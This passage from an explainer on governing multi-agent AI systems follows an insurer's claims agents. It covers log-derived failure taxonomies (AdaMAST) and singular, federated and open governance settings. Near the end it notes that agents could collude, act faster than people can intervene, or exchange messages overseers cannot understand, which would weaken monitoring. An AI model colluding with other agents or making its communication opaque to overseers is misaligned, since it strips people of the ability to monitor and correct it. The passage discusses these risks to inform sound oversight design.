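Someone then has to sort the failures by type. Cemri and colleagues' 14 labels are a good start, but they are general and don't include one for "paid after a hold". *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents AdaMAST, a method that produces labels from a system's own logs without anyone writing the labels or annotating the logs. The labels cover failures of the whole system, of particular roles and of the subject area. On a benchmark called TRAIL, they reproduced experts' judgements better than the benchmark's own hand-written list. A claims team would still need people to check a sample, because a model that sorts the logs may miss the same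 things as the agents it checks.

### Where the operator's control ends

The insurer can make all these changes because it runs all three agents. In their August 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They distinguish it from two settings in which an organisation has less control. In federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The table applies these categories to the insurer.

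| Setting | What the insurer can control | What it can't control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: only its own three agents | Roles, message forms, permissions, tests and logs | – |
| Federated: repair firms' agents join under a shared agreement | Its own agents, and whether to accept the agreement | The other firms' role text, models and incentives |
| Open: customers' personal assistants contact the intake agent | Its own agents, and what they accept from outsiders | Who the other agents are, what instructions they have and how many appear at once |

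In the federated setting, the insurer could ask repair firms to use its handoff form and let an independent party inspect their logs, but it couldn't rewrite a repair agent whose goal is to get the highest price. In the open setting, the insurer may not know whom an agent works for, and some failures appear only when large numbers of agents interact. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls then depend increasingly on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

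Having authority over every agent doesn't guarantee effective control either. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may act faster than people can intervene, and their messages may become hard for people to understand. Some oversight methods also depend on features of current models that later ones may lack. For example, an insurer that reads its agents' messages to detect collusion would need another method if people could no longer understand those messages.

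Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify which setting a system belongs to and which controls are available there before deciding whether to deploy it. For example, the insurer might let customers' assistants submit documents to the intake agent but block all outside messages to the agent that can send money.
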